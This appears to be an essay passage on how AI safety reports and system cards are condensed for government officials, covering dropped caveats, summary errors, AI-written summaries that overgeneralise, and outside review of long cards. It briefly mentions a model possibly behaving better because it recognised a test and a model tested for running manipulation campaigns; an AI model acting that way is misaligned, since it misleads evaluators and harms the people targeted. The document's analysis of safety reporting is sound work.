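The fixed space for a caveat is probably the best feature of the summary view, because an author who needs to save words can't simply delete it. For the invented result of 6 failures in 200 runs, the three notes might read:

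- What it measures: how often the model broke its instructions in a set of test tasks.
- Main caveat: the model may have behaved better because it recognised the test.
- Intended for: people comparing versions of the model, not predicting failures in ordinary use.

An author with space for only one main caveat still has to choose which one to include. If a single badly worded task had caused all six failures, that would matter more than whether the model recognised the test.

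The scheme's developers interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. All the policy specialists said that officials need clear conclusions because they have little time for technical detail. One called the time saved by the cards "huge". This is encouraging, but it is one interviewee's opinion of the cards' usefulness, given to the people who developed them. The developers were still planning systematic usability tests when the paper appeared.

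A clear layout also can't supply information that nobody published. The scheme covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of its combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. 98.2% of the pairs of model and test had results from only one party. Of 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 had scores that differed by more than the scheme's 5% threshold. Some of these differences could be chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

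Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) make a separate proposal with a similar name, *EvalCards*. They reviewed 68 papers on reporting and found that results are often scattered across several documents and full of technical terms. They propose a brief card for each model, with space for the developer's safety tests and for outside assessments.

One of their example cards, for a small Qwen3 model, has "N.A" in every safety and outside assessment field, so a reader can see at a glance that there are no results to look at. Another, for a version of the OLMo 2 model, gives a safety score of 80.6 but doesn't explain what the score measures. An official could easily take it to mean that the model is safe 80.6% of the time, the same mistake that users of evidence summaries made with "Effectiveness: 67%".

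### What summaries leave out

Cutting a caveat can reverse the impression a result gives. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run a campaign to influence people. The model's score fell within the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to distinguish between capable models and its targets were simulated people.

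An adviser with room for one line might write "The model reached a threshold for harmful manipulation" or "The manipulation test was inconclusive". Both are consistent with the card, but the first sounds alarming and the second sounds as if there is nothing to report. A better line would be "A version without safeguards scored high enough to cause concern, but only against simulated people."

A short version can just as easily leave out the test conditions. OpenAI built one set of tests for GPT-6 Astra from conversations that its earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Suppose one in every thousand ordinary conversations was of this kind, and a model failed in 5% of those and none of the others. Its failure rate in ordinary use would be 1 in 20,000. A summary that gave only the 5% would lead readers to overestimate that rate by a factor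 of 1,000.

A summary can also contain an error. When Anthropic published its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the executive summary described the alignment risk as "low", while the body of the card called it "very low". The company corrected the summary on 25 June. Until then, anyone who read only the summary would have seen the wrong rating.

This mistake made the next card harder to understand. When Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in September, a minister whose adviser had copied "low" from the uncorrected June summary would have seen no change. The adviser would have noticed that the company had become more worried only by reading the body of the June card or by returning to the card after the correction.

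Reports can change after people have summarised them. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and revised it several times that month. On 9 September it explained the limitations of its alignment tests in more detail, including that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September it corrected results from a health test that it had set up wrongly. A briefing note written on the first day would lack both changes, so briefing notes should give the date of the version they describe.

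### Summaries written by AI

An adviser who has no time for a 200-page report may ask an AI model to summarise it. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the research supported. An example would be changing "the treatment was effective in this trial" to "the treatment is effective".

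Most of the models overgeneralised. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. The models were more likely to overgeneralise when told to avoid inaccuracies than when simply asked for a summary.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared AI summaries with summaries written by people, and found that the odds of overgeneralising were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). They describe this as nearly five times more likely, but the ratio of probabilities is smaller and depends on how often the human summaries overgeneralised. If 10% of them did, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 35% of the AI summaries did. If 40% did, it would mean about 76%, which is less than twice the human rate.

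Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in that study, but all of them date from early 2025 or before. AI models have improved a great deal since, so these rates probably don't describe current models, but better performance on other tasks does not guarantee more careful summaries. A passage from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by Mowshowitz, describes an exercise on biological research in which the model cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated the novelty of some minor variations on existing work. An adviser needs the same judgement to decide which findings in a report are important, although the exercise did not test summarising.

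Overgeneralisation may be a bigger problem for safety reports than for medical papers, because so many safety results apply only to a particular set of tests. An adviser can catch such errors by asking the AI for the page and exact sentence behind each claim, then checking the two or three claims the minister is most likely to repeat.

thezvi reports that Fable 5 could not answer questions about its own system card, though Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, did so well. An adviser who used Opus 4.8 instead would be relying on Anthropic's product to explain Anthropic's own safety report. Nobody has shown that such summaries favour the developer, but comparing one with a summary from a rival company's model takes only a few minutes and would help catch any bias as well as ordinary mistakes.

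### The case for long reports

The main argument for a long report is that people other than its author can check it, as Mowshowitz did in a review of the Mythos 5.2 card. Anthropic had decided that the model did not pass one of the company's autonomy thresholds, which depends partly on how much the model speeds up AI research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in a new report that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast. Mowshowitz compared the two and concluded that Anthropic could not be confident in its decision.

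The comparison is not exact because METR's estimate was for a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. He agrees with Anthropic on other points, including the decision that the model had not reached the second threshold for biological weapons, but he asks what test result would have crossed that threshold. A minister could ask the company the same question without knowing any biology.

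A three-page summary would have shown Mowshowitz what Anthropic decided, but not enough of the evidence to dispute it. Officials who never open a system card can therefore still benefit from its length, as long as someone they listen to has read it. This also saves time. If 50 officials each spent four hours on a card, they would use 200 hours. One expert could read it and spend ten minutes explaining it to each official in about 12 hours of the expert's time.

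But this arrangement makes officials dependent on the expert, who may have strong opinions, and turns a written safety report into another kind of briefing. Few people read the cards closely, and those who do may skip chapters that interest them less. If everyone turned first to the chapter on autonomy, they might all miss a mistake in the one on biology. A government could reduce this risk by assigning each chapter to a different specialist.

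Length can also protect a developer from criticism. A company that describes a serious problem on page 131 can truthfully say it disclosed the problem, even if no official finds it. Checking a report is only useful if the company also has to respond. Dhar and colleagues recommend that every report come with a form for disputing its claims, a named team responsible for replying, and a deadline.

Difficult material is easier to understand in writing than in speech, but mainly when readers have time to reread it. Most officials will have time to reread a few pages at most. A developer could therefore put its main findings on the first page, with the reason for each and the page where the evidence begins. Anthropic's new rating might read: "Alignment risk: low, previously very low, because recent incidents have made us less certain. See page 42." A minister could repeat that accurately, and an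 adviser could check the evidence first.
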